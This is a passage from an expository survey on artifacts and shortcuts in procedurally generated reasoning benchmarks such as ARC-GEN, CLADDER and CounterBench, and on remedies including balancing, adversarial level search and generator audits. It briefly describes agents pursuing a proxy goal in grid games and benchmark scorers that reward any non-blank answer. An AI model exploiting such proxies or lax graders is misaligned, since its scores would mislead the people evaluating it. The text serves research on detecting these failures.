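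This test is meant to detect memorised instances. Both versions use the same sentence templates and kinds of statement, so a model that relied on an artifact of the generator could still pass. Detecting that reliance would require puzzles from a held-out generator.

### Imitating puzzles that people made

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of human-made puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The first version has 400 training tasks, most with only three to five examples. For each task, *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) provides a generator that imitates the original examples as closely as possible. As with planting, the program has access to the output while it builds the input, which makes most of the generators easier to write than a solver.

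In one task, for example, the original grids show three pink rectangles on a 15×15 cyan background, and the solver must outline the rectangles in green and fill any holes with yellow. ARC-GEN keeps the number of rectangles, the colours and the grid size the same, while RE-ARC, an earlier generator, varies all of them.

Moffitt checked the ARC-GEN and RE-ARC generators against solution programs from another project, BARC. The programs succeeded on all of ARC-GEN's examples but only 3.7 per cent of RE-ARC's. They had evidently relied on features that never change in the original tasks. For example, if a rule covers rectangles of any colour but the original examples show only pink ones, a program that looks for pink relies on a shortcut. ARC-GEN's examples would not reveal this because they closely imitate the originals.

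ARC-GEN can reproduce every original example, so its support includes them, but its probabilities may still be wrong because five examples are too few to estimate a distribution. The generator is well suited to catching memorised outputs. Google used 100,000 of its examples, an average of 250 per task, to check entries in a competition for the shortest programs that solve the 400 tasks.

### Current models on logic puzzles

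General-purpose models have improved so quickly at logic puzzles that scores soon go out of date. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on 20 types of puzzle. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none, OpenAI's o3 solved 3 per cent in early 2025, and scores rose sharply from November 2025.

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports an even faster change. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each failed all 200 test puzzles in three sets: difficult Sudokus (Sudoku-Extreme), a logic puzzle called Snowflake, and difficult mazes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time, usually in under a minute. Sudoku-Extreme was much harder for them.

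Small networks trained specifically on such puzzles can do very well. In *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026), a network with 7 million parameters solved 99.5 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two other small networks, HRM and TRM, on 4×4 Sudokus after they had learned to solve 9×9 ones. Neither solved any, while GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model that struggled with 9×9 puzzles, solved them all. The small networks' failure can't be due to greater difficulty, and the paper concludes that they hadn't learned the rules of Sudoku. But networks trained only on 3×3 boxes have had no chance to learn where the 2×2 boxes of a smaller grid begin, so their method could be correct for every 9×9 puzzle and still fail at any other size.

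## Testing a finished language model on a generated benchmark

An evaluator who tests a finished language model rarely knows which problems it saw in training and can't train a second copy on another generator. That rules out the cross-generator matrix and the transfer gap. The four remaining methods are to remove information that the task requires (an *ablation*), edit individual instances, train a simple baseline on the same benchmark, and test the model on an independent benchmark for the same ability.

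Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, applied versions of all four to CLADDER, a widely used generator of questions about cause and effect. They conclude that language models most likely do well on CLADDER by exploiting superficial patterns learned from its data. Their results show that a high CLADDER score is poor evidence of causal reasoning. The results show much less about how the models reach their answers, and some count against the shortcut explanation.

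### How CLADDER makes its questions

The generator for CLADDER, a 2023 benchmark, picks a question type, some probabilities and a *causal graph*, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects. It then computes the answer and writes the problem as a short story that ends with a yes/no question. The ten question types cover how often things occur together, what an action would change, and what would have happened if something had been different.

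One common type asks about the *average treatment effect*, which is how much doing X changes the chance of Y:

$$P(Y{=}1\mid do(X{=}1))-P(Y{=}1\mid do(X{=}0)).$$

Here $do(X{=}1)$ means that someone sets X to 1 instead of observing that it is 1. If no *confounder* (a third factor that influences both X and Y) is present, the effect of X on Y equals $P(Y{=}1\mid X{=}1) - P(Y{=}1\mid X{=}0)$. A confounder can make this difference larger or smaller than the effect.

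Clarke and colleagues found that anyone can answer almost all of these questions by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". This works even when the story gives as many as seven probabilities. Comparing the two is the right method when the graph has no confounder, but when it has one, the comparison is a shortcut that happens to give the right answer on CLADDER.

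They also read the generator's code and found three ways in which it fixes answers in advance:

- In the easy version of the data, the effects in all 37 everyday stories have consistent directions, so knowing the story is often enough. The hard version reverses the directions.
- In some graphs, X and Y are separate causes of a third variable. X then can't affect Y, whatever the probabilities are.
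- For *collider bias* questions, the code sets the answer from the wording alone. If the question asks whether X affects Y, the answer is always "no", and if it asks whether X does not affect Y, the answer is always "yes".

The second item is hardly a shortcut, since seeing from the arrows that X can't affect Y is causal reasoning. The third is ambiguous because a model that accounts for collider bias gives the same answers as one that relies only on whether the word "not" appears. Collider bias is the misleading correlation that appears between two independent causes when one looks only at cases where their shared effect occurred. For instance, if talent and looks both help people become famous, the two may seem related among celebrities.

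### A random forest that scores 87 per cent

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest on 40 features of the text, including the question's length, the presence of phrases such as "more likely" and "instead of", the first, second and last probabilities, and some comparisons and products of those probabilities. None of the features directly described the causal graph. The forest scored 87 per cent in cross-validation, about as well as many current language models.

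Some of these features are part of the correct calculation. In a question without a confounder, checking whether the first probability is larger than the second is the whole calculation, and products of probabilities appear in the correct formulas for several other question types. The forest therefore does part of the right arithmetic without determining when it applies. Scoring 87 per cent on CLADDER still requires no understanding of causal graphs, so an evaluator should compare a language model's score with that figure instead of 50 per cent.

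According to Clarke and colleagues, Pacchiardi and colleagues found CLADDER to be among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts. The two results are compatible because the best earlier baseline for CLADDER counted words and word pairs. A linear model with those features can learn that "62%" often goes with "yes", but it can't determine whether the first number in a story is larger than the second.

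Language models can also quickly learn to answer CLADDER questions. Clarke and colleagues chose four open models that had probably not seen CLADDER in training. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52.1 and 63.9 per cent. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples from the public data, all four exceeded 80 per cent on the newly generated questions, and after 16,000 they exceeded 94 per cent. The models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters but improved at about the same rate, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that the models were learning superficial features.

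That experiment shows how little exposure a model needs, but it can't show whether the models learned shortcuts or the correct formulas, because the test questions came from the same generator, using held-out seeds.

### Newer models are more exposed and more capable

Scores on CLADDER have risen steadily with model release date, from slightly above chance to more than 90 per cent. Newer models have had more opportunity to train on CLADDER data, which is now in many public repositories. Clarke and colleagues also cite another team's observation that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLADDER-style text without being asked. But newer models are also better at reasoning in general, and a plot of scores against release dates can't distinguish better reasoning from exposure to the benchmark.

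GPT-5.5 scored 94.7 per cent on the new questions and between 94.1 and 95.2 per cent on four published sets, so memorised questions gave it no noticeable advantage. The published sets include the easy and hard versions, in which the effects run in opposite directions. A model that relied on the usual direction for each story would do well on one and badly on the other, but GPT-5.5 scored 94.2 and 94.5 per cent on them.

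Switching on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before answering, raised GPT-5.5's score from 81.4 to 94.7 per cent and GPT-5.2's from 76.3 to 91.7. The setting doesn't change a model's training data, so exposure to that data alone can't explain these gains.

The models can also compare two probabilities without learning this from CLADDER. Before fine-tuning, the four open models scored between 79.5 and 97.3 per cent on questions about the average treatment effect, although they scored close to chance on many other question types.

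### Comparing the forest and the models by question type

If language models relied on the same patterns as the random forest, they should do well on the same question types. The table compares their accuracy. "Reasoning" means a medium reasoning setting.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
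| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Marginal probability | 93.8% | 82.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Explaining away | 92.2% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 70.5% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Natural indirect effect | 81.5% | 79.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2% | 80.2% | 89.6% | 91.1% |
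| Backdoor adjustment (74 questions) | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

The first and last rows are hard to explain with shortcuts learned from CLADDER. The collider bias pattern is the simplest in the benchmark, since a single word gives the answer. A model that had learned CLADDER's patterns should have learned this one, yet GPT-5.6 Sol got only 69.7 per cent of these questions right. Deterministic counterfactuals ask what would have happened under definite rules, without probabilities. The text of these questions was no use to the forest, but both models answered more than 93 per cent correctly.

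The effect of treatment on the treated is the effect of X among those who received it. Comparing two probabilities is enough to answer nearly all of these questions, and the forest scored 99.0 per cent. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored ten points lower, so it can't have applied that comparison consistently.

The forest uses only one possible set of shortcuts, and a language model could have found others in the deterministic counterfactuals. But nobody has identified any, and it would be odd for a model to learn such shortcuts and miss the collider bias pattern.

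### Removing the graph

Each CLADDER story begins with background conditions and a description of the causal graph. Clarke and colleagues removed the background, then the graph, then both. The overall accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. They argue that the models are unlikely to be doing formal causal reasoning, since the graph is essential for it.

A model that reads the graph correctly could produce the same result. When the graph is missing, a sensible default is to assume that nothing confounds X and Y and compare the two probabilities. If that default gives the right answer to a share $d$ of the questions, the accuracy of a model that is perfect with the graph falls by only $1-d$ without it. The random forest scored 96.8 per cent on average treatment effects without reading the graph, so $d$ may be about 0.97 for this question type, which would make the expected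 loss about three percentage points. In other types, a model can infer something about the missing graph from which probabilities the story gives. For example, if the story gives the chance of Y for every combination of X and Z, then Z probably matters.

The small drop shows that CLADDER's questions seldom require the graph. That is a serious weakness in a test of causal reasoning, but the benchmark would have it whatever method the models used.

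### Removing the numbers

Clarke and colleagues then made the answer impossible to calculate by removing the first probability, the second, or all of them. They expected scores to fall to chance, 50 per cent, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above it.

That expectation is too strict. Suppose a question asks whether $p_2$ is larger than $p_1$, and only $p_2$ is visible. If it is 90 per cent, the missing number is probably smaller. When both numbers are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, guessing this way is right with probability $\max(p_2,1-p_2)$, and the average is

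$$\int_0^1 \max(p,1-p)\,dp=\frac34.$$

A model could therefore score 25 points above chance on such questions just by making a reasonable guess.

Removing all the numbers gives a model less to guess from, but questions about collider bias and deterministic counterfactuals don't need them. These two types make up 14 per cent of the test. A model that answered 94 per cent of them correctly and guessed on the rest of the test would score about 56 per cent. The everyday stories also help, because a model may know which way an effect usually runs. That would be a shortcut, but it would come from general knowledge rather than from CLADDER.

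In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks without the questions. Every model did better than random guessing, and GPT-5 chose the correct option for 55.7 per cent of a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 explanations that three models wrote for these science questions. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to infer the question. When they tried to infer the question, their guess matched the real one in 83 per cent of the cases they answered correctly and 9 per cent of those they answered wrongly.

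A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues treat the explanations as soft evidence, although they passed three standard checks. Even so, a score above chance on incomplete input isn't enough to establish a shortcut.

Two changes would make the CLADDER ablations more informative. First, the evaluator could allow "cannot be determined" as an answer, since a model limited to "yes" and "no" has to guess when the ablated question lacks the information needed to answer it. Second, the evaluator could replace everyday words with nonsense words so that general knowledge would not help. Any remaining accuracy would then have to come from the wording, the remaining numbers or artifacts of the generator.

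### Deleting one word at a time

Clarke and colleagues also deleted single tokens, which are words or parts of words, from questions about marginal probability. They ran GPT-5.2 100 times on each original question, then 100 times with each token missing. On one question, the model was always right until they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", and then it was almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question, it was right only 8 per cent of the time, but deleting any one of several unimportant tokens raised its accuracy to almost 100 per cent.

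Such large swings are a good reason not to trust the model's individual answers. Clarke and colleagues also see them as strong evidence of superficial patterns, but errors in arithmetic could have the same effect. A marginal question asks whether something is more likely than not overall. Suppose X occurs in 40 per cent of cases, Y follows 70 per cent of the time when X occurs, and 40 per cent of the time otherwise. The chance of Y is

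$$0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4=0.52.$$

A model that estimates this probability without working through the steps could easily land just below 0.5, and a trivial change in the text might move its estimate above 0.5. GPT-5.2 scored 74.9 per cent on marginal questions without reasoning and 99.1 per cent with it. Poor arithmetic is the better explanation if the swings disappear with reasoning switched on, or if they occur mainly when the true probability is near 50 per cent.

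Edits with a known effect on the answer are easier to interpret than deletions. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, a question asks which of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the bottle. The edit removed the suspected clue but kept a correct answer in the same position.

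Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) automated edits of this kind in *RE-IMAGINE*. Their program translates a problem into code, changes the code, runs it to get the new answer, and describes the change in English. On a set of school mathematics problems, replacing only the numbers lowered the accuracy of nearly all models by around 10 per cent, even though the steps stayed the same. This suggests some memorisation, but the new numbers may also have been harder to calculate with.

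On CLADDER, adding a sentence that revised an earlier fact lowered accuracy by about 20 per cent, while adding irrelevant information did less harm. But a revision also adds a step to the problem, so part of that drop could be due to greater difficulty. Xu and colleagues compared mathematics problems with equal numbers of steps and still found a drop, but they don't report that comparison for CLADDER. The models they tested were also considerably weaker than today's.

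### CounterBench

For an independent check, Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench, a newer benchmark of yes/no questions about counterfactuals. Its questions resemble CLADDER's but use abstract variable names. The researchers argue that if models had learned causal reasoning, they should do well on both benchmarks.

| Model | CounterBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seven commercial models, two of them also tested with reasoning | 48.6–52.2% |
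| Four open models before fine-tuning | 50.4–50.8% |
| The same four after 4,000 CLADDER examples | 59.2–71.5% |
| Random forest | 79.1% |

With 1,200 questions, guessing has a standard error of 1.4 points, so none of the commercial models scored detectably differently from guessing. This appears to be the strongest evidence in the study, because a model that solves 94 per cent of one set of counterfactual questions and 50 per cent of another doesn't seem to have a general method.

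But the other rows don't fit the explanation that commercial models learned CLADDER's patterns. Fine-tuning on CLADDER raised the open models' CounterBench scores by 9 to 21 points, so if the commercial models had learned the same patterns in the same way, they should have gained too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial models don't seem to use the features that transferred.

If the random forest can predict 79 per cent of CounterBench's answers from surface features, CounterBench has strong artifacts of its own and can't serve as a clean reference. The score is also puzzling because Clarke and colleagues describe the forest as transferring from CLADDER, where it did no better than chance on deterministic counterfactuals, apparently the type most similar to CounterBench's questions.

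Everything from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost exactly 50 per cent, which is also suspicious. A partly capable model, or one with a partly useful shortcut, would normally score higher. The commercial models were told to answer in one word, and a fault in the prompt, the answer key or the program that read the answers could also produce scores near 50 per cent. Before attributing the scores to a failure of reasoning, an evaluator should solve a sample of the questions by hand and read the models' complete answers to them.

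### The same procedure in a different form

A model may also fail on a second benchmark because it can't apply a familiar procedure to an unfamiliar format. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* with planning problems, each written in English, as a graph and as Python code. The task is to find the shortest time needed to finish a set of steps, some of which can run in parallel. If one step takes 10 minutes, another takes 30, and a 5-minute step has to follow both, the answer is 35 minutes.

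The underlying problem and the method are the same in all three forms, so the difficulty of the planning can't explain a difference in performance. The researchers trained small language models on one form and tested them on all three, which gives a cross-generator matrix in which only the format changes. Models trained on graphs or code improved greatly on those forms but not reliably on English. After training on graphs alone, one model added up all the times in the English problems, which would give 45 minutes in the example.

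The order of training also mattered. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 78.2 per cent of the English problems after training on graphs and then on English, compared with 69.8 per cent after the same number of steps on English alone. When the order was reversed, it solved only 43.1 per cent, so a model can lose much of its skill in one format while learning another.

These were small models, and a leading model may do much better on a new format. CounterBench also differs from CLADDER in its names, wording and answers all at once. Rewriting CLADDER's questions in CounterBench's style would show how much of the gap comes from the style. A good score on the rewritten questions wouldn't rule out a shortcut, however, because the probabilities and graphs would be unchanged, and a model could still answer by comparing the first two probabilities.

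### Pairs of questions that differ only in the graph

A better test would use pairs of questions with identical probabilities and different arrows, chosen so that the answers are opposite. Suppose X, Y and Z are events with these probabilities:

| | Without X | With X |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of Y when Z is absent | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of Y when Z is present | 30% | 40% |
| Chance that Z is present | 20% | 80% |

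Overall, Y occurs in $0.8\times80+0.2\times30=70$ per cent of cases without X and in $0.2\times90+0.8\times40=50$ per cent of cases with it.

In the first question of the pair, Z is a confounder, with arrows to both X and Y. X might be a drug, Y recovery, and Z a severe illness that makes doctors more likely to prescribe the drug. Comparing patients with equally severe illness then gives the true effect, and X raises the chance of Y by 10 percentage points. In the second question, the arrow between X and Z is reversed, so Z is a side effect of the drug that hinders recovery. The overall figures now give the true effect, and X lowers the chance of Y by 20 percentage points.

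A model that ignores the arrows gives the same answer to both questions, whatever rule it uses, so it gets exactly one right and scores 50 per cent. Removing the description of the graph should also bring every model down to 50 per cent, so the correct result of this ablation is known in advance. Nonsense names would keep a model from inferring the arrows from general knowledge. A model that reads the graph but makes arithmetic mistakes will sometimes get both questions wrong, so the pattern of errors helps distinguish it from a model that ignores the arrows.

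If leading models answered nearly all such pairs correctly, shortcuts like the random forest's could not explain their accuracy. If the models usually got only one question in each pair right, Clarke and colleagues would have much stronger evidence that the models ignore the graph, though not that they learned to do so from CLADDER.

An evaluator can also check the formula a model writes instead of its final "yes" or "no". He, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a program for this in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*. It applies the rules of probability and *do-calculus* to the model's formula. The do-calculus rules specify when one can drop an observation or an action, or exchange one for the other, without changing the result. If the program reaches the reference formula, it accepts the model's formula as correct.

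On CLADDER, the program accepted 94 per cent of the expressions from Mistral-7B, a small open model, while exact matching accepted 58 per cent. The program also accepted 90 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but in tests by Clarke and colleagues that model gave the right yes/no answer only 55.7 per cent of the time. The two tests used different prompts and questions, so the comparison is rough, but a model may be able to write down the right quantity and then fail to calculate it. An expression such as $P(Y\mid do(X))$ may also just restate the question in symbols. The paired questions would need a formula that uses only observable probabilities. For a confounder, this formula is a weighted sum over the values of Z. The program by He and colleagues works with single conditional probabilities, so it would need to be extended to handle the sum.

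### Training a model on a known artifact

None of these tests would show whether exposure to an artifact makes a model use it. To test that, an evaluator needs access to the training data and has to train models on versions of it with and without the artifact. Xin did this in the experiment described earlier, using GooseReason-0.7M, a corpus of 700,000 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, code and science. Only the correct options come from real documents, so a model trained on the corpus could learn to recognise human writing instead of solving the problems.

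The classifier that detected this artifact used five properties of each option, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. It scored 0.562 overall and about 0.58 for mathematics and science, but only 0.416 for code, which is worse than guessing.

Xin inspected ten of the code questions and found that every wrong option was the correct code with one small change, such as < in place of >. This similarity explains why the classifier found no signal, but not why it did worse than chance. As with PetriBench's paired nets, the reason may be that near-copies with opposite labels were split between the training and test data.

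For the training experiment, Xin had a language model paraphrase every option, right and wrong, so that all of them were machine-written. For code, the rewriting changed only variable names, comments and layout, because a full paraphrase might have corrected the deliberate errors. One copy of Qwen3-1.7B then trained on the original questions and another on the rewritten ones, with 1,000 questions per subject for each. Xin tested both on 900 held-out questions in three versions:

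| Training data | Original options | All options rewritten | Rewritten, with one wrong option restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.3% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Rewritten | 29.9% | 23.3% | 20.7% |

Xin's null result rests on the drop from the second column to the third, which is no larger for the model trained on the original data. But the third version doesn't seem to test whether a model has learned to pick human writing. A language model wrote all the original wrong options, so restoring one still leaves no human writing among the choices. A proper test would use a passage from another real document as a wrong option.

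The drop from the first column to the second is more relevant, because rewriting removes the only human-written option. The drop is 7.1 points for the model trained on original data and 6.6 for the other, which also gives no sign that training created a shortcut. But the difference between the two drops has a standard error of roughly three points, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Testing the model before any training would show whether it already preferred human writing.

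Each model also trained for only 60 steps with a batch size of eight, so it saw at most 480 of its 3,000 questions. In mathematics, both scored below 17 per cent on the original options, where guessing would give 25 per cent, perhaps because a limit of 16 tokens cut off some answers. They were clearly above chance only in science, at about 40 per cent, and rewriting the options there lowered their scores by 8.4 and 8.7 points. Showing that the artifact is harmless would require a longer run with several training seeds.

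## Making generators whose artifacts are less useful

Every generator favours some instances over others, so a designer can't remove all its artifacts. But the designer can make shortcuts fail often enough in training that a model gains more by learning the task. The table compares the main ways of doing this and two ways of keeping the final test independent.

| Remedy | Main cost | How it can fail |
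|---|---|---|
| Balance a known feature | Discarded instances | Another feature becomes a better clue |
| Mix several generators | Writing and checking more programs | The model learns to tell the generators apart |
| Add instances on which the shortcut is wrong | Someone has to know the shortcut | There are too few of them |
| Search for the worst case | More computing, and sometimes worse typical results | The search can't leave the generator's support |
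| Keep the generator private | Outsiders can't check it | Other developers write their own version |
| Add human-made tests | Time and expert labour | There are too few problems, or models have memorised them |

### Balancing one feature can strengthen another

The usual way to balance a feature is *rejection sampling*, generating more instances than needed and discarding some of the more common kind. In the earlier example of Wilson mazes on the 2×3 grid, with the route from A to C, "right" is the correct first step in 10 of the 15 mazes. Discarding half of those 10 at random makes "right" and "down" equally common.

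| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score for always answering "right" | 67% | 50% |
| Score for answering "right" if the top row is open, otherwise "down" | 87% | 90% |
| Mazes with a two-step route | 53% | 40% |

Balancing removed one shortcut and improved another. It also made short routes rarer, because every two-step route begins with a step to the right.

The designer could balance the answers separately for each route length. But "right" is the only possible answer in a two-step maze, so the designer would have to discard all the two-step mazes, along with three of the five mazes where the answer is "down". Only four of the 15 mazes would remain. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, balancing also became rapidly harder as the researchers considered more features together. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) describes the general dilemma that too little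 balancing leaves misleading correlations in the data, while too much discards information that a model should use.

If the task has a symmetry, the designer may not need to discard anything. Random quarter-turns, for example, balance the directions in square mazes.

### Mixing generators

Mixing generators weakens any shortcut that works on only one of them, but it can also create a new one. Suppose the answer is "yes" in 70 per cent of one generator's logic problems and 30 per cent of another's. In an equal mixture, half the answers are "yes", so the data look balanced. But a model that recognises which generator made a problem can still score 70 per cent by giving that generator's more common answer.

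*When More is Less* (2023) studied a similar problem in medical data, where a disease was more common at one hospital than at another. Balancing the disease rates between hospitals often improved the models' results for the worst-performing group. It helped more consistently when it didn't reduce the amount of data. A procedural generator can make new examples to replace any the designer discards, so balancing the answers within each generator before mixing is a sensible precaution.

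Mixing generators also doesn't guarantee that a model learns a general method. BERT trained on both SimpleLogic samplers still failed on a slightly changed third sampler, and adding loops to DT-Net's training mazes made it worse at large mazes. The robot policy trained on four map generators did well on all four, but that doesn't show how it would do on a fifth.

### Finding the levels on which a shortcut fails

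A designer who knows about a shortcut can add instances on which it gives the wrong answer. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the agents' tendency to ignore it. A shortcut that nobody has noticed is harder to deal with, especially when the generator rarely makes an instance that would expose it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested a way to find those instances automatically in three small grid games. In one, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, because it usually leads to the same behaviour as the true goal. The researchers call a level *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the proxy goal there can miss out on reward.

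Ordinary training picks levels at random. If the reward is between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the levels are distinguishing, an agent that always goes to the corner gets an average reward at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. When $\alpha$ is 1 per cent, this loss may be too small for training to correct.

The alternative is to choose levels by *regret*, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result on a level:

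$$G(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta).$$

Here $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the average reward of agent $\pi$ on level $\theta$. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner. An adversary that looks for high regret will therefore pick those levels more often, which gives the agent more practice on them. The researchers prove that if training brings the agent's worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on every mixture of the available levels.

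In the experiments, the adversary was a program that stored 4,096 levels. One version sampled levels from the generator and kept those with the highest regret. A stronger version, called ACCEL, also altered copies of stored levels by changing the walls or moving the mouse.

The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 10 per cent. In the corner game and a game with keys and chests, agents trained on random levels pursued the proxy until about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In the third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1 per cent was enough to stop this. All the adversarial methods worked at 1 per cent in the corner game. ACCEL worked in all three games at every positive share tested, provided it was given the highest possible reward on each level.

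Calculating the maximum reward for a level requires a program that can solve it. Many puzzle generators come with a solver, but a designer may not have one for a complicated game. When ACCEL had to estimate the maximum from the agent's own best results, it did worse than random training in the game with keys and chests.

In the two cheese games, adversarial training also took nearly twice as long as random training, at about 80 minutes per run instead of 40. But in the dish game, 1.5 billion steps of random training did less to prevent the failure at the lowest shares than 200 million steps of most adversarial methods.

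The 10 per cent threshold depends partly on how easily the agent can detect the proxy, so it isn't a general rule. In the dish game, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, even random training was fairly robust when distinguishing levels were rare.

### Searching a generator's parameters

The adversary has to look for levels with high regret, not low reward, because some levels are impossible. When the researchers set it to minimise reward in the corner game, mazes with unreachable cheese usually made up about 80 per cent of the levels it stored. Agents can't earn a reward on those levels, so they learn nothing from them.

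If the model could work out the answer to every instance, the adversary can search for large errors directly. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) did this with generators of simple three-dimensional scenes. Between 13 and 69 numbers control each scene's lighting, layout, shapes or poses. The networks learn to estimate the direction a surface faces, pick out the pixels that belong to a chair, or locate a person's joints. The generators avoid hiding the chair or person behind other objects.

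Their training method runs 16 searches alongside the network:

1. Each search draws 14 sets of parameters from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. The generator renders the scenes, and the program measures the network's error on each one.
3. The search shifts its distribution towards the parameters that caused the largest errors.
4. The network trains on these 224 scenes and 32 random ones.

Every 40 steps, the program restarts a quarter of the searches, choosing those that have found only small errors or are too close to another search.

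Nugent and Deng then searched for each trained network's largest error, using six search methods with a million scenes each. They also tested each network on the worst scenes found for the other 24 networks trained on the same task. Across the four tasks, the largest error was lower by an average factor of 2.11 than with random training, and by a factor of 1.75 than with the best alternative, which drew random scenes and gave more weight to difficult ones.

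Typical results were slightly worse. In the joint-locating task, the largest error fell from 742 to 389 millimetres, but the median error rose from 16 to 27. The method was also unstable. When Nugent and Deng repeated the surface task 15 times, two of the networks still had errors above 40 degrees, close to the average of 43 for random training.

A search of this kind works best when small changes to the parameters make small changes to the scene. In an early version of the chair generator, moving an object slightly also gave it an unrelated colour. A search that finds no serious failure may still have missed one. For the adversarially trained networks, the separate searches found an average worst error of 1.13 on simple chair scenes, but testing them on scenes found for other networks raised it to 3.11.

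In an ordinary maze program, neighbouring seeds give unrelated mazes. A designer could search over the wall weights in Kruskal's algorithm instead of over seeds. Changing one weight replaces at most one open passage with another. The weights can be set to produce any perfect maze, including long, winding ones that random weights almost never produce.

### Why the search can't leave the support

A search over those weights will still never find a maze with a loop. If $S_g$ is the support of generator $g$, the search is looking for

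$$\max_{x\in S_g}\text{error}(f,x),$$

where $f$ is the model. An instance outside $S_g$ can't affect this maximum, however long the search runs. Dead-end filling, which DT-Net seemed to imitate, solves every perfect maze. Its largest error under any perfect-maze generator is therefore zero, although it fails on mazes with loops.

The minimax-regret experiments ran into the same limit. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL couldn't find any by changing the walls or moving the mouse. It succeeded when the researchers also let it move the cheese. This in effect gave it a generator with a larger support, but the researchers had to choose to allow that edit.

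Nugent and Deng likewise trained and tested their networks within the same parameter space. They leave open how well the improvement would carry over to real images.

### Private generators and human-made tests

Keeping a generator's code private prevents other developers from training on its exact output, but they can still write their own generator for the same task. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collects 35 logic tasks for training language models, many of them taken from existing benchmarks. Nearly all the benchmark makers had not published their generation methods, so Liu and colleagues wrote their own code for 33 of the tasks.

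Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Clarke and colleagues read CLADDER's public code and discovered that the wording of a collider bias question reveals its answer. A benchmark maker could let independent reviewers inspect private code, or publish it when retiring the benchmark.

Human-made tests avoid the generator's artifacts altogether, but they take a lot of work to write and become less useful once models have trained on them. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small language models on generated mathematics problems and tested them on MATH, a collection of human-written competition problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 48.5 to 58.2 per cent, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only from 45.1 to 46.2. In Wu and colleagues' tests, another Qwen2.5 model had completed many MATH-500 problems word for word, so some of Qwen's larger gain may come from better use of problems already in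 its training data. On GSM8K, a set of simpler human-written problems, both models gained only 0.5 points, well within sampling error.

### Generator collections for training reasoning models

Developers now use large collections of generators to train reasoning models. The Reasoning Gym library (Stojanovski and colleagues) and SynLogic are mainly for reinforcement learning. *REASONING CORE* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) introduced 50 more generators, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic, planning and code. These are mainly for training a model to reproduce short correct answers.

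Reasoning Core's planning and game generators also invent new rules along with each starting position, so a model can't rely on patterns specific to one fixed game. Its design checklist recommends a shortcut baseline that uses features such as words, length and formatting, but the automatic checks built into every generator don't test for shortcuts.

Sileo and colleagues also audited the two older collections. Language models reviewed the code and answered sample problems, and people checked the suspected faults. The audit confirmed serious faults in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine of SynLogic's generators. For example:

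- In a Reasoning Gym task that asks whether a simulated pattern will stop changing, the scorer gives full credit to any answer that isn't blank.
- Reasoning Gym's rectangle-counting task uses the number of rectangles that the program drew as the answer, although overlapping borders can form others.
- SynLogic's generator for Futoshiki, a number puzzle with "greater than" and "less than" signs, chooses the signs at random without checking the stored solution. At the default setting of four signs, only one solution in 16 is expected to satisfy them all.

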